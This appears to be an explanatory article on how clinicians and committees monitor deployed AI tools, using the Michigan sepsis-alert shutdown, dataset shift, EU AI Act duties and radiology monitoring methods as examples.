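# How Subject-Matter Experts Oversee AI Systems in Operation

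## What expert oversight of a working AI system involves

Organisations that use an AI system often ask subject-matter experts to monitor it. These experts have professional knowledge of the field in which the system operates, but they need not know how its makers built it. Nurses and physicians monitor systems that flag sick patients, forecasters monitor weather models, and child-welfare staff monitor systems that score reports of neglect. Their work includes catching wrong outputs, recognising when the system has stopped working properly, and warning the people who depend on it so that they can switch to another tool or method. The University of Michigan's hospital did much of this work in April 2020, when it turned off an AI alert for sepsis.

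### The Michigan sepsis alert

Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to find patients at risk before they are obviously ill. Michigan used the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as a penalised logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted items from a patient's record and converts the sum into a score, here between 0 and 100. The model produced a new score every 20 minutes. Epic had developed it on pooled records from three health care organisations, not including Michigan. A score of six or more set off an alert, a threshold the hospital's operations committee chose from within Epic's suggested range of five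 to eight.

An alert threshold of six is low. Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at the hospital, explained in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score reflects the percentage chance of a patient developing sepsis in the next six hours. Taken at face value, a score of six meant about a 6 per cent chance. After an alert, a nurse or doctor had to look at the patient and decide what to do. Systems that give a score, alert or recommendation to a person who makes the decision are called decision support, and the people who rely on the output to do their work are called end users.

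The hospital stopped the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that Singh co-signed, attribute the decision to spurious alerts, which arose because the pandemic had changed the patient population and, with it, the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. They give no more detail, but the clinical background helps explain the change. Fever in a hospital patient is ordinarily a useful sign of bacterial infection. But it is also a typical symptom of COVID-19 pneumonia, and few COVID-19 patients had a bacterial infection as well. The review *Antibiotic Therapy in the Treatment of COVID-19 Pneumonia* cites a meta-analysis of more than 3,000 patients that put the rate at 3.5 per cent. Fever was therefore a much weaker sign of bacterial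 infection on wards full of COVID-19 patients.

This is dataset shift, a mismatch between the data developers used to build a system and the data it now receives. In this case, the model's surroundings had changed although nobody had altered the model.

Nurses noticed first and, according to Singh, reported that alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable". The hospital's committee for governing clinical AI, which Singh chaired, was responsible for the decision to stop.

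The letter, the university's account and the later study of alert volumes do not cover what the hospital then told its nurses and physicians, or what they used in place of the alert. The shutdown was also less final than the letter's word "decommission" suggests. The model apparently kept computing scores in the background, since Kamran and colleagues later analysed Michigan scores running to December 2020. The live alerts also came back at some point. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that Michigan was using the original model for real-time alerts until a second version replaced it, and their Michigan data on that version begin in November 2024. They do not say when the alerts returned or whether the old model had to pass any test first.

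### How many alerts, and were they wrong?

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' impression against data. They took the model's scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, and aligned each hospital's data to the week of its first COVID-19 case. They applied the threshold of six at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

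| Week, relative to first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before and the third week after, daily alerts rose by 43 per cent while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. The nurses were right about the volume of alerts, and Michigan's pause came while alerts were rising steeply. The pattern was clearest in larger hospitals and varied more among smaller ones.

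Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. Dataset shift may explain the rise in alerts, but hospitals had also cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them warranted an alert. The cancellations can explain why a higher share of patients had alerts, but they cannot by themselves explain 410 more alerts a day, because sending low-risk patients home adds no alerts. The extra alerts had to come from patients who were newly admitted or getting worse, and many of those patients were in danger. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. The overload at Michigan is therefore well documented, but the claim that the alerts lost accuracy rests on the clinical judgment of the people who were there, who may well have been right. Wong and colleagues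 point out that even accurate alerts could have done harm, since the routines that staff follow after a sepsis alert mostly assume a bacterial infection.

### Errors, malfunctions and the baseline

An error is a single wrong output, such as an alert for a patient who does not have sepsis. A system that works exactly as intended still produces errors at some rate, and at Michigan the rate was high well before the pandemic. Researchers there examined 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. According to a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases even though it sent alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. The 18 per cent figure covers whole hospital stays, so it is not comparable with the daily shares in the table. A patient who triggered an alert had a 12 per cent chance of having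 sepsis later in the stay. Singh said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would have to evaluate eight people to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

A malfunction is a state in which the system performs worse than its baseline, either for all cases or for one kind of case. The baseline is the performance that the organisation measured and accepted when it put the system into use at that site. Without a baseline, an overseer learns very little from hearing that "the alerts are mostly wrong", because at Michigan they had always been mostly wrong. The 2018–2019 figures are the closest thing to a published baseline for this hospital, and they did not appear until 2021, after the shutdown.

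A baseline also depends on what the hospital wants from the tool. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Kamran and colleagues found a value of 0.62 at Michigan when they counted every score from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they excluded scores that came after clinicians had started ordering antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests, the value fell to 0.47. Much of the model's apparent skill came from picking up signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis. A hospital that wanted a reminder might accept 0.62, but the tool did not work as an early warning.

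### Checking one case and judging the whole system

Case-level oversight means checking individual outputs and overriding the wrong ones as they occur. An override is a decision to depart from what the system recommends. For example, a nurse who receives a sepsis alert might examine the patient, find no sign of sepsis and override the alert. This protects the patient from needless treatment, but it reveals very little about whether the system is working normally. If each alert has a 12 per cent chance of being right, and alerts are independent, seven in a row will all be false about 41 per cent of the time even when nothing is wrong with the system.

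System-level oversight means judging from many cases whether the system as a whole still works. The Michigan nurses contributed to it when they reported that alerts had multiplied across their wards, a pattern they could not have seen in any single patient's chart. The same nurses also judged individual alerts, presumably often in the same shift. The two tasks require different evidence, and someone who is good at judging individual alerts can be poor at judging the system. For example, a clinician may correctly override every false alert for a month without mentioning that there are twice as many as before.

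Finlayson and colleagues divide the system-level work between clinicians and a governance committee. Clinicians should note where the model's predictions differ from their own judgment and often consider whether their own practice is unusual or has recently changed. The committee has to make reporting easy, run technical monitoring, and tell people who report concerns what happened as a result. The letter also includes a checklist of changes that tend to cause dataset shift.

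### A definition of oversight, and its loop

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a broader account in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar for computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They wrote it partly because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, but researchers and practitioners had no shared idea of what that oversight should consist of. Their working definition describes human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Technology may support them, and several people or organisations often share the work. Under this definition, oversight is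 effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

Gaube and colleagues call oversight "deliberate" because an organisation has to designate people for it, train them and give them a place in its structure, rather than expect it to arise incidentally. An overseer is therefore someone assigned to monitor the system and to intervene when it puts people at risk. The Michigan committee fits that description, but the nurses may not. They were end users and subject-matter experts, and their reports served to monitor the system, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone had given them that job or they simply complained because the alerts had become unbearable.

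The framework separates a task layer, where people and the AI system do the work, from an oversight layer, where people watch that work and step in. The oversight layer usually needs dividing further:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. This is case-level oversight under another name.
- Systemic oversight looks across many cases and leads to changes in the system or in how people use it. It corresponds to system-level oversight.
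- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to require retraining of a model.

The framework allows domain experts to take part in systemic oversight, although the usual example is a developer watching for a decline in performance. Its roles describe functions, and one person can perform several. In its main illustration, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on CT scans of the head. A radiologist who uses the tool belongs to the task layer. The same radiologist acts as a real-time overseer when overriding a wrong finding, and can also report a pattern of strange results to the systemic layer.

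Overseers at every layer repeat the same four steps: monitor, assess risk, decide, and intervene. In the CT example, the radiologist spots a false result, assesses whether it endangers the patient, decides to override it, and changes the report. A clinical safety officer follows summary figures on a dashboard and assesses how a growing pattern of missed or false findings would affect care. A governance committee then decides to limit the tool to certain groups of patients, and the intervention is to suspend it for the affected conditions. Because each intervention changes the work, the overseers must monitor its effects, which starts the loop again.

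Monitoring fails if the overseer never receives the relevant signs, doesn't notice them, or misreads them. Intervention fails if the overseer lacks the authority or skill to act, or if no workable action exists at that moment. At Michigan, the nurses needed no special equipment to see the signs because they received the alerts, and a committee with the power to stop the alerts already existed. Interpreting the signs was the difficult part because the surge had two plausible explanations.

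### From watching to warning

Expert oversight starts once an organisation has chosen its overseers and settled what they may do. They watch the system's outputs and the conditions around it, such as new kinds of patients or new equipment. When something looks wrong, they have to work out whether the system is malfunctioning or only making its ordinary errors, a judgment that researchers have tested in experiments. If it is malfunctioning, someone decides whether to keep it running, restrict it to the cases it still handles well, or suspend it. End users then need to hear what is wrong, which cases it affects, and which fallback tool or method to use in the meantime.

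The last task is easy to leave out. In the CT example, the clinical lead who suspends the tool informs the digital health team and reports to the vendor. The example does not include telling the radiologists, who read the scans and have patients waiting.

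## Choosing the overseers and giving them authority

Pausing the alerts at Michigan depended on both the nurses, who could see that alerts had multiplied, and the committee, which could switch them off. An organisation that appoints overseers has to combine that knowledge and power deliberately, either in one person or in several people who can reliably reach each other.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

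*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to examine what an individual overseer needs to reduce risk. Its definition of an effective overseer has four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the overseer can change what the system does, or what follows from its output. How much power they need depends on the setting. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who checks an AI tool for assessing university applications may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and report the problem to the supplier. Oversight fails when the power is only apparent, as when a stop button doesn't work or nobody reads the forms that hospital staff fill in to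 report bad alerts.

Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough, even if imperfectly, to recognise the risk and choose an action that would reduce it. But if a safety officer's dashboard for a head CT tool counts the scans the tool flagged and omits the radiologists' final reports, the officer has no direct way to learn how many bleeds the tool missed.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through, which takes attention as well as freedom. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. The oversight fails even though the controls work and the person knows how to use them. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect, and hospitals cannot easily rule it out.

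An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk and give proper weight to other people's interests. In an extreme failure, a racist overseer of university admissions overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Ordinary failures are harder to spot. An overseer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand to avoid writing the report. A physician who campaigned for the hospital to buy a tool may be slow to conclude that it has stopped working.

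Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. It follows that a hospital cannot fairly blame a nurse for harm the nurse had no working means to prevent. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* advises organisations not to make a clinician accountable without providing the means to exercise that accountability.

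This argument is conceptual, and nobody has yet shown that overseers who meet the four conditions catch more malfunctions. The definition also describes a single person. Sterz and colleagues do not count monitoring a system's performance as human oversight in the strict sense, although they think the conditions fit other roles too. In system-level oversight, different people often meet different conditions, as the nurses and the committee did at Michigan. An organisation should therefore ask whether the group as a whole meets all four, and whether what one member knows will reach the member who can act.

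### Front-line users, committees and data scientists

Organisations can assign oversight of an AI tool to the people who already use it, to a separate expert or committee, or to a data-science team that consults experts.

| Who oversees | What they see well | What they tend to miss | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line users, alongside their own work | The patient behind each output; sudden changes on their own ward | Totals across wards; slow changes; often, cases the tool did not flag | Time away from patients; conflict between the two roles |
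| A separate expert or committee | Reports from many users; figures from several sites | Problems nobody reports; events between meetings | Paid expert time; delay |
| A data-science team that consults experts | Changes in inputs and scores across all cases | Whether a change matters to patients | Scarce specialist staff, plus the experts' time |

Although front-line users seem the cheapest choice because they are already there, their main job can conflict with oversight. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also correct any unfairness in the AI system that ranks them. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason to overlook it. A radiologist with a long queue of unread scans similarly has a reason to accept the tool's finding and move on.

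Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, makes this worse. It grows when a system works reliably, because people then reasonably turn their attention to other things and are likely to be watching less closely when the system fails. Users can partly protect their judgment by forming their own view before they see the output, but they accept a system less readily when it makes them do this.

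A committee is less exposed to daily pressure. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a narrative review, recommends that a multidisciplinary committee define acceptable uses, classify clinical risk and name accountable owners. It also calls for escalation procedures, explicit rules for overrides and a plan for withdrawing a high-risk tool. The advice is sensible, but it comes from a review of the literature, not a trial of committees. Committees can also be slow to respond, so someone needs the power to act between meetings. Most of the 2020 surge in sepsis alerts came within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case, and a committee that meets monthly could have missed it.

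In industry, oversight tends to shift to data scientists. Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, interviewed 36 people at Siemens, startups, technical associations and research institutes. The interviewees disagreed about who should monitor a working system. Some named automation engineers, service technicians or operators, who would need training and well-designed dashboards. Others said that people without deep knowledge of AI could not manage the range of tasks, so the job would return to AI engineers and data scientists. Several thought the job was too broad for one person and expected whole teams to do it, but noted that such staff are scarce. The interviewees also disagreed about what to monitor. Some would watch the model and others the incoming data. One suggestion for certain uses was to watch only a business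 measure, such as factory throughput, and investigate when it fell.

The sample probably biases the answer, because data scientists were the largest group and only one of the 36 interviewees was a domain expert. Even so, the interviewees repeatedly said they needed domain experts to set the baseline, choose test cases and confirm whether a model had decided correctly. Without access to an expert, a data scientist could need months to acquire the missing knowledge. Many data scientists also disliked taking responsibility for the systems they had built, because they found the systems hard to test. Putting data scientists in sole charge of oversight would therefore give the job to people who doubt they can do it alone.

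In the Michigan surge, a data scientist could have counted the extra alerts faster and more exactly than any nurse, but it took clinical knowledge to work out whether the patients were sicker or COVID-19 fevers had triggered false alerts. The sensible arrangement for a hospital is probably for front-line users to report problems, a data team to supply the figures, and a named clinician to have the time to interpret both and the power to pause the tool.

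### The clinical safety officer in England

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has a formal post, the clinical safety officer, that resembles this named clinician. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it, require each organisation to nominate one. Under the versions issued in 2018, the officer must be a suitably qualified and experienced clinician, hold current registration with a professional body, and know how to manage risk in clinical settings.

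The officer makes sure that the organisation follows its process for managing clinical risk. Staff first list in a hazard log the ways the software could harm patients. For each hazard, they estimate how severe and how likely the harm would be, and record what they will do to reduce the risk. They then use this evidence to argue, in a clinical safety case report, that the software is safe enough to use in that setting. For a head CT tool that moves suspected bleeds up the reading list, one hazard is that it misses a bleed and the scan waits longer than it should. Staff might reduce this risk by setting a maximum waiting time for every scan, flagged or not.

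After the software goes live, DCB0160 requires the organisation to collect and review safety concerns and incidents, and to reconsider the safety case if they undermine it. If radiologists reported several missed bleeds after the hospital replaced a scanner, the officer would have to check whether the original safety argument still held.

Of the four conditions, the post meets the one on knowledge well but the one on power less fully. Senior management supplies the resources and authorises deployment, so an officer's power to stop a live tool depends largely on the hospital's own procedures. The 2018 standards also cover health software in general, and an organisation could follow them without tracking an AI tool's accuracy. NHS England has since begun reviewing both standards, so the current wording may differ.

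### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act divides the duties between the provider, which supplies a system, and the deployer, which puts it to use. Article 14 mainly concerns design. The provider of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as the circumstances warrant, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
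- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

The list covers both case-level and system-level oversight, but Sterz and colleagues point out that it omits the system's inputs. This is a problem because dataset shift begins in the inputs. An overseer may interpret every output correctly and still not know that a new scanner has changed the images.

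Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires a deployer, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not specify a qualification or how much authority is enough, but a hospital would struggle to satisfy it by appointing someone who can only raise objections. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, advise hospitals to start training well before the duty takes effect, since staff cannot sensibly override a system whose limits they don't understand. They cite an EU-commissioned study in which only 26 per cent of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. Fines for breaching the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

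These duties would have applied from August 2026, but in June the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the package for doing little more than buying time. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the oversight obligations themselves did not change. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already regulates. A head CT tool is normally a medical device, so the August 2028 date is likely to apply. The earlier date could apply if regulators treated the tool as emergency patient triage, which is listed in Annex III.

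### How common the role is

Formal oversight by clinicians seems to be rare, although nobody has counted it well. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue oversight after launch. The paper's title overstates this finding, because 12 studies is a small sample and the researchers may have left out arrangements that existed.

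Monitoring of some kind is more common. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, cites a national sample in which 58.1 per cent of US hospitals monitored AI after putting it into use in 2024. Most of those hospitals had no continuous check for drift, meaning gradual change in the data or in the model's performance. A hospital could also count towards the figure without a clinician in charge of the monitoring. Part of the explanation is that hospitals rarely have funding for this kind of monitoring, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, which also reports that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated.

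### What the work is like

Appointing an overseer does not ensure that they will keep paying attention. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for exercises. Each week they read at least five anonymised conversations and wrote comments about how the assistant had behaved. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

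The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they did the work. But they complained that the task was repetitive, which one tutor called "like a chore", and that they could not tell whether their comments made any difference. For the first two months the comments had no effect, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before changing what students saw. Over the term, the tutors brought up the oversight task less and less at their meetings.

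The tutors also did not share a clear idea of how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had marked something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Such inconsistency would be especially damaging in an overseer who is supposed to notice deterioration. If the overseer's standard changes from week to week, a change in the ratings may come from the overseer and not from the system.

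In week nine the researchers revised the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' comments, asking for shorter explanations and hints that gave less away. They also added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review, and the tutors valued it because they could pick the more interesting ones. The filter would be risky for system-level oversight, since an overseer who picks interesting cases no longer sees a representative sample. Another new feature let tutors show each other unusual conversations, which they had already been doing through private channels. Afterwards, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, roughly their sense of understanding the task and doing it well. The tutors doubted until the end whether their comments mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for a missing link between an overseer's intervention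 and its result.

The tutors were computing students in a low-stakes setting. Nobody measured how many of the assistant's faults they caught, so the study is better evidence about motivation than about detection. Still, a senior radiologist could easily lose interest for the same reasons, and a hospital can address most of those reasons in the job description.

### A role description for a head CT tool

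The example below is for an imaginary hospital whose AI tool flags suspected bleeding on head CT scans and moves those scans up the reading list. Radiologists still read every scan. The hours and time limits are illustrative and don't come from research, so a hospital can adjust them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Recognise when the tool performs worse than its baseline, for all head scans or for one kind, and act before patients come to harm |
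| Overseer | A consultant neuroradiologist who reads head CT scans every week and had no part in buying the tool |
| Deputy | A second radiologist with the same training and powers, who covers leave; the on-call radiologist can reach one of the two at any hour |
| Time | Half a day a week, with a colleague taking over the equivalent clinical work |
| Training | The tool's intended use and known weaknesses; practice on scans that include wrong outputs; how to read the monitoring figures |
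| Written standard | The accepted baseline, with agreed examples of what counts as a missed bleed and a false flag |
| Information | Weekly figures from the data team that compare the tool's output with final radiology reports, including a random sample of unflagged scans; advance notice of changes to scanners, software or patient groups |
| Reports from users | One button in the reading software; the overseer replies within two working days and later tells the sender what happened |
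| Powers without further approval | Pause the tool for the whole hospital or for one scanner, for up to 72 hours; order an urgent analysis; tell radiologists and emergency staff about the pause and the fallback |
| Decisions for the AI committee | Extend a pause, restrict the tool permanently, change its settings or withdraw it |
| Protection | Only the medical director can reverse a pause, in writing and with reasons |
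| Reporting line | The committee chair and the clinical safety officer, not the manager who bought the tool |
| Review | Every six months, the committee checks whether the overseer had the promised time and information, and which reports led to a change |

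## What to watch while the system is in use

The neuroradiologist who oversees the head CT tool has half a day a week to judge whether it still matches its baseline. Patients' later outcomes are the most direct evidence, but they can take years to arrive. Earlier evidence is easier to get but also easier to misread. The overseer can hear about a new scanner before it takes its first image. Later evidence comes from changes in the tool's inputs and outputs, its users' reactions, and expert review of sampled cases.

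### Changes upstream of the system

An upstream change alters the data before they reach the AI system, for example when the hospital buys a new scanner, adopts a different blood test or updates its record software. AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, a summary from a US government agency for health care research, describes several detailed cases and a survey of chief medical informatics officers. Nearly all health systems had experienced decision support malfunctions, and most respondents reported at least one in the previous 12 months. The causes included software updates, differences in codes and data fields, rules that staff had accidentally switched on or off, and faults in connected systems. These problems often went undetected.

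In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site that made a routine upgrade to its mammography software. The AI tool's recall rate, the share of mammograms it marked for further tests, tripled to nearly 50 per cent. The upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images, although the AI tool itself was unchanged. Staff calibrated a new threshold for the upgraded software, and the rate returned to what clinicians expected.

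Sometimes the AI tool itself changes. After an update to a tool that measures lung nodules on CT, staff at another site compared scans that both versions had analysed. The versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80 per cent of cases. In about 20 per cent of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to alter follow-up. Staff could not tell from this audit which version was better.

Since October 2024, UK regulations have required radiology departments to keep an inventory of such software, including the current version and the year they installed it. The year is too coarse to explain a sudden jump in alerts, so an overseer should record the exact date. News of a change is a reason to check the system, but many changes do no harm. A harmful change may also go unannounced, for example when a technician renames a data field without knowing that a model depends on it.

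### The dataset shift checklist

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* provides a checklist for this kind of vigilance, with 14 questions about technology, population and setting, and behaviour. For each, it lists separately what front-line clinicians should report and what a governance committee should check.

| Has this changed? | What front-line clinicians can report | What the committee checks |
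|---|---|---|
| **Technology** | | |
| Devices that supply the data | A new scanning or testing protocol | Device types against those the model expects |
| Terms and codes in the records | New note templates that IT staff may miss | IT changes across the institution |
| Record software | Wrongly mapped fields; odd results for one patient group | Statistical changes in inputs and outputs |
| **Population and setting** | | |
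| Patient demographics | Patients unlike those the service usually sees | Accuracy for each group |
| Type of clinic | Outputs that make less sense in the new setting | A silent trial before launch |
| Treatments or standards of care | Risk scores that run too high or too low | Accuracy, and predicted against actual risk |
| How common the disease is | The same, for a particular group | Diagnoses over time |
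| Season | Scores that go wrong at one time of year | Seasonal patterns in performance |
| New diseases or unexpected events | A recent event that may affect the model | Performance, and clinicians' reports |
| **Behaviour** | | |
| Incentives, such as payment rules | Models that rely on diagnostic codes | Planned changes in coding |
| Patients' behaviour | Trends in the clinic or the literature | Assumptions built into the model |
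| Clinical practice | Subtle changes in routine | Major changes in policy |
| Definitions of disease | New definitions from clinical societies | Performance under the new criteria |
| Users' reliance on the AI | Their own bias | Signs of over-reliance and under-reliance |

A radiographer knows about a change in scanning protocol the day it happens, but detecting that patients have become slightly older requires figures for the whole hospital. A few of the checklist's entries are unrealistic for front-line staff. If a physician sees ten patients a month whose predicted risk is 20 per cent, about two should have the predicted event. If the true risk falls to 10 per cent, about one will, and nobody could distinguish that difference from chance. The checklist is also expert advice, and the letter does not compare what hospitals find with and without it.

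*Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, gives the evidence behind each question. For record software, it describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. The model's accuracy fell suddenly when the data management software changed from CareVue to MetaVision. The two products recorded the same measurements slightly differently, and the model relied on CareVue's way of recording them. A bedside nurse would have had little to notice, since the switch did not change the patient's blood pressure. A committee that plotted every input by week would probably have seen several of them jump on the day of the switch. Once researchers understood the cause, they modified the data input and the model worked with both products.

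Front-line staff are best placed to know when clinical practice has changed. Researchers tested a commercial melanoma-detection neural network on the same skin lesions before and after marking them with a surgical pen. Specificity, the share of harmless lesions that the network correctly cleared, differed by up to 40 per cent depending on the marker. If a clinic started circling suspicious moles before photographing them, the committee might see more melanoma warnings, with no new patients, cameras or software to explain them. The nurse who marks the moles would know what had changed, but would have to realise that it mattered and tell someone.

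### Inputs and outputs, before anyone knows the right answers

Ground truth is the correct answer for each case, such as whether a patient had a bleed. Hospitals often learn it late or never. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring with two kinds of measurement that don't need ground truth immediately.

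Temporal stability is how consistently inputs and outputs keep the same pattern over time. For the head CT tool, inputs could include patients' ages and scanner settings, and outputs could include the share of scans it flags. Predictive divergence is how far the tool's current predictions are from those it made when deployment began. Comparing against this fixed starting point can reveal a slow drift that looks harmless from one week to the next.

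One measure of that distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the starting distribution of outputs, Q is the current one and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ).

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If the head CT tool flagged 10 per cent of scans at the start and flags 20 per cent now, the divergence is only about 0.014, even though the flag rate has doubled. Staff therefore have to learn how much it normally fluctuates at their site before they set an alarm.

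Venugopal and colleagues illustrate the method with scores from one scanner. After a software update in week 6, the divergence crossed the alarm threshold in week 7. Staff investigated and rolled back part of the update in week 8. They also paused the AI triage tool while they fixed errors in image preparation, and retested it before turning it back on. By week 10 the scores were normal. When ground truth is delayed, staff can also use estimates of the tool's uncertainty to decide which cases to review first.

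These methods have a blind spot. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, distinguish three kinds of shift, writing X for the inputs and Y for the correct answers:

- In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Younger patients arrive, for example, but the same signs still indicate the same disease.
- In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. An outbreak makes the disease more common, but it looks the same in each patient.
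- In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes but P(X) does not. New guidelines, for example, attach a different diagnosis to the same findings.

A fixed model's outputs depend only on its inputs. In a pure concept shift, the pattern of inputs stays the same, so the pattern of outputs does too, and neither measurement changes even as more of the answers become wrong. The measurements can also change when a tool is working properly. In an outbreak, it should flag more patients, and at Michigan sicker patients could explain part of the surge in sepsis alerts. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review by Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), calls the relation between such indirect measures and actual performance "highly unpredictable".

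Totals can also hide a fault in one part of the service. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested one algorithm on images from three devices. When the researchers gave each device its own threshold, the number of flagged mammograms fell by nearly a third. An overseer should therefore break the figures down by device.

Missing outputs matter as well. The Royal College of Radiologists gives an illustrative case of a head CT triage tool not designed for children. A radiographer saw an abnormality on a child's scan but did not alert anyone, assuming the tool would move the scan up the list. The child's report was several hours late. A count of scans with no AI result, broken down by age, could have exposed this gap before it caused a delay.

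### Disagreement among models as a warning

Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, describe a warning that reaches radiologists while they are still looking at the scan. Their Ensemble Monitoring Model monitors an AI tool for detecting brain bleeds and requires no access to the tool's inner workings. The researchers trained its five submodels, which have different designs, to do the same job as the tool. The tool and the submodels examine each scan independently. The monitor then calculates what share of the submodels agree with the tool and converts it into a level of confidence. According to Carey, in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, the radiologist sees this level as red, yellow or green. Red is a reason to look more closely or ask for a second opinion.

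The researchers tested the monitor on nearly 3,000 scans, with a tool that the US regulator had cleared. When the tool reported a bleed, the warnings increased accuracy by up to 38.57 per cent, and false alarms (warnings about correct answers) stayed under 1 per cent. This held whether 5 per cent of patients had a bleed, as among outpatients, or 30 per cent, as in emergency departments. When the tool reported no bleed, the balance between accuracy gains and false alarms was best when 30 per cent of patients had a bleed. Where bleeds were rare, false alarms often outweighed the gains.

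An example shows why. If 50 of 1,000 outpatient scans have a bleed, and a tool is right on 90 per cent of scans with a bleed and 90 per cent of those without, it will report 140 bleeds. Of those reports, 95 will be false, so warnings can help catch many errors. The tool will also report 860 clear scans, but only five of those reports will be wrong, so almost any warning about them will be a false alarm.

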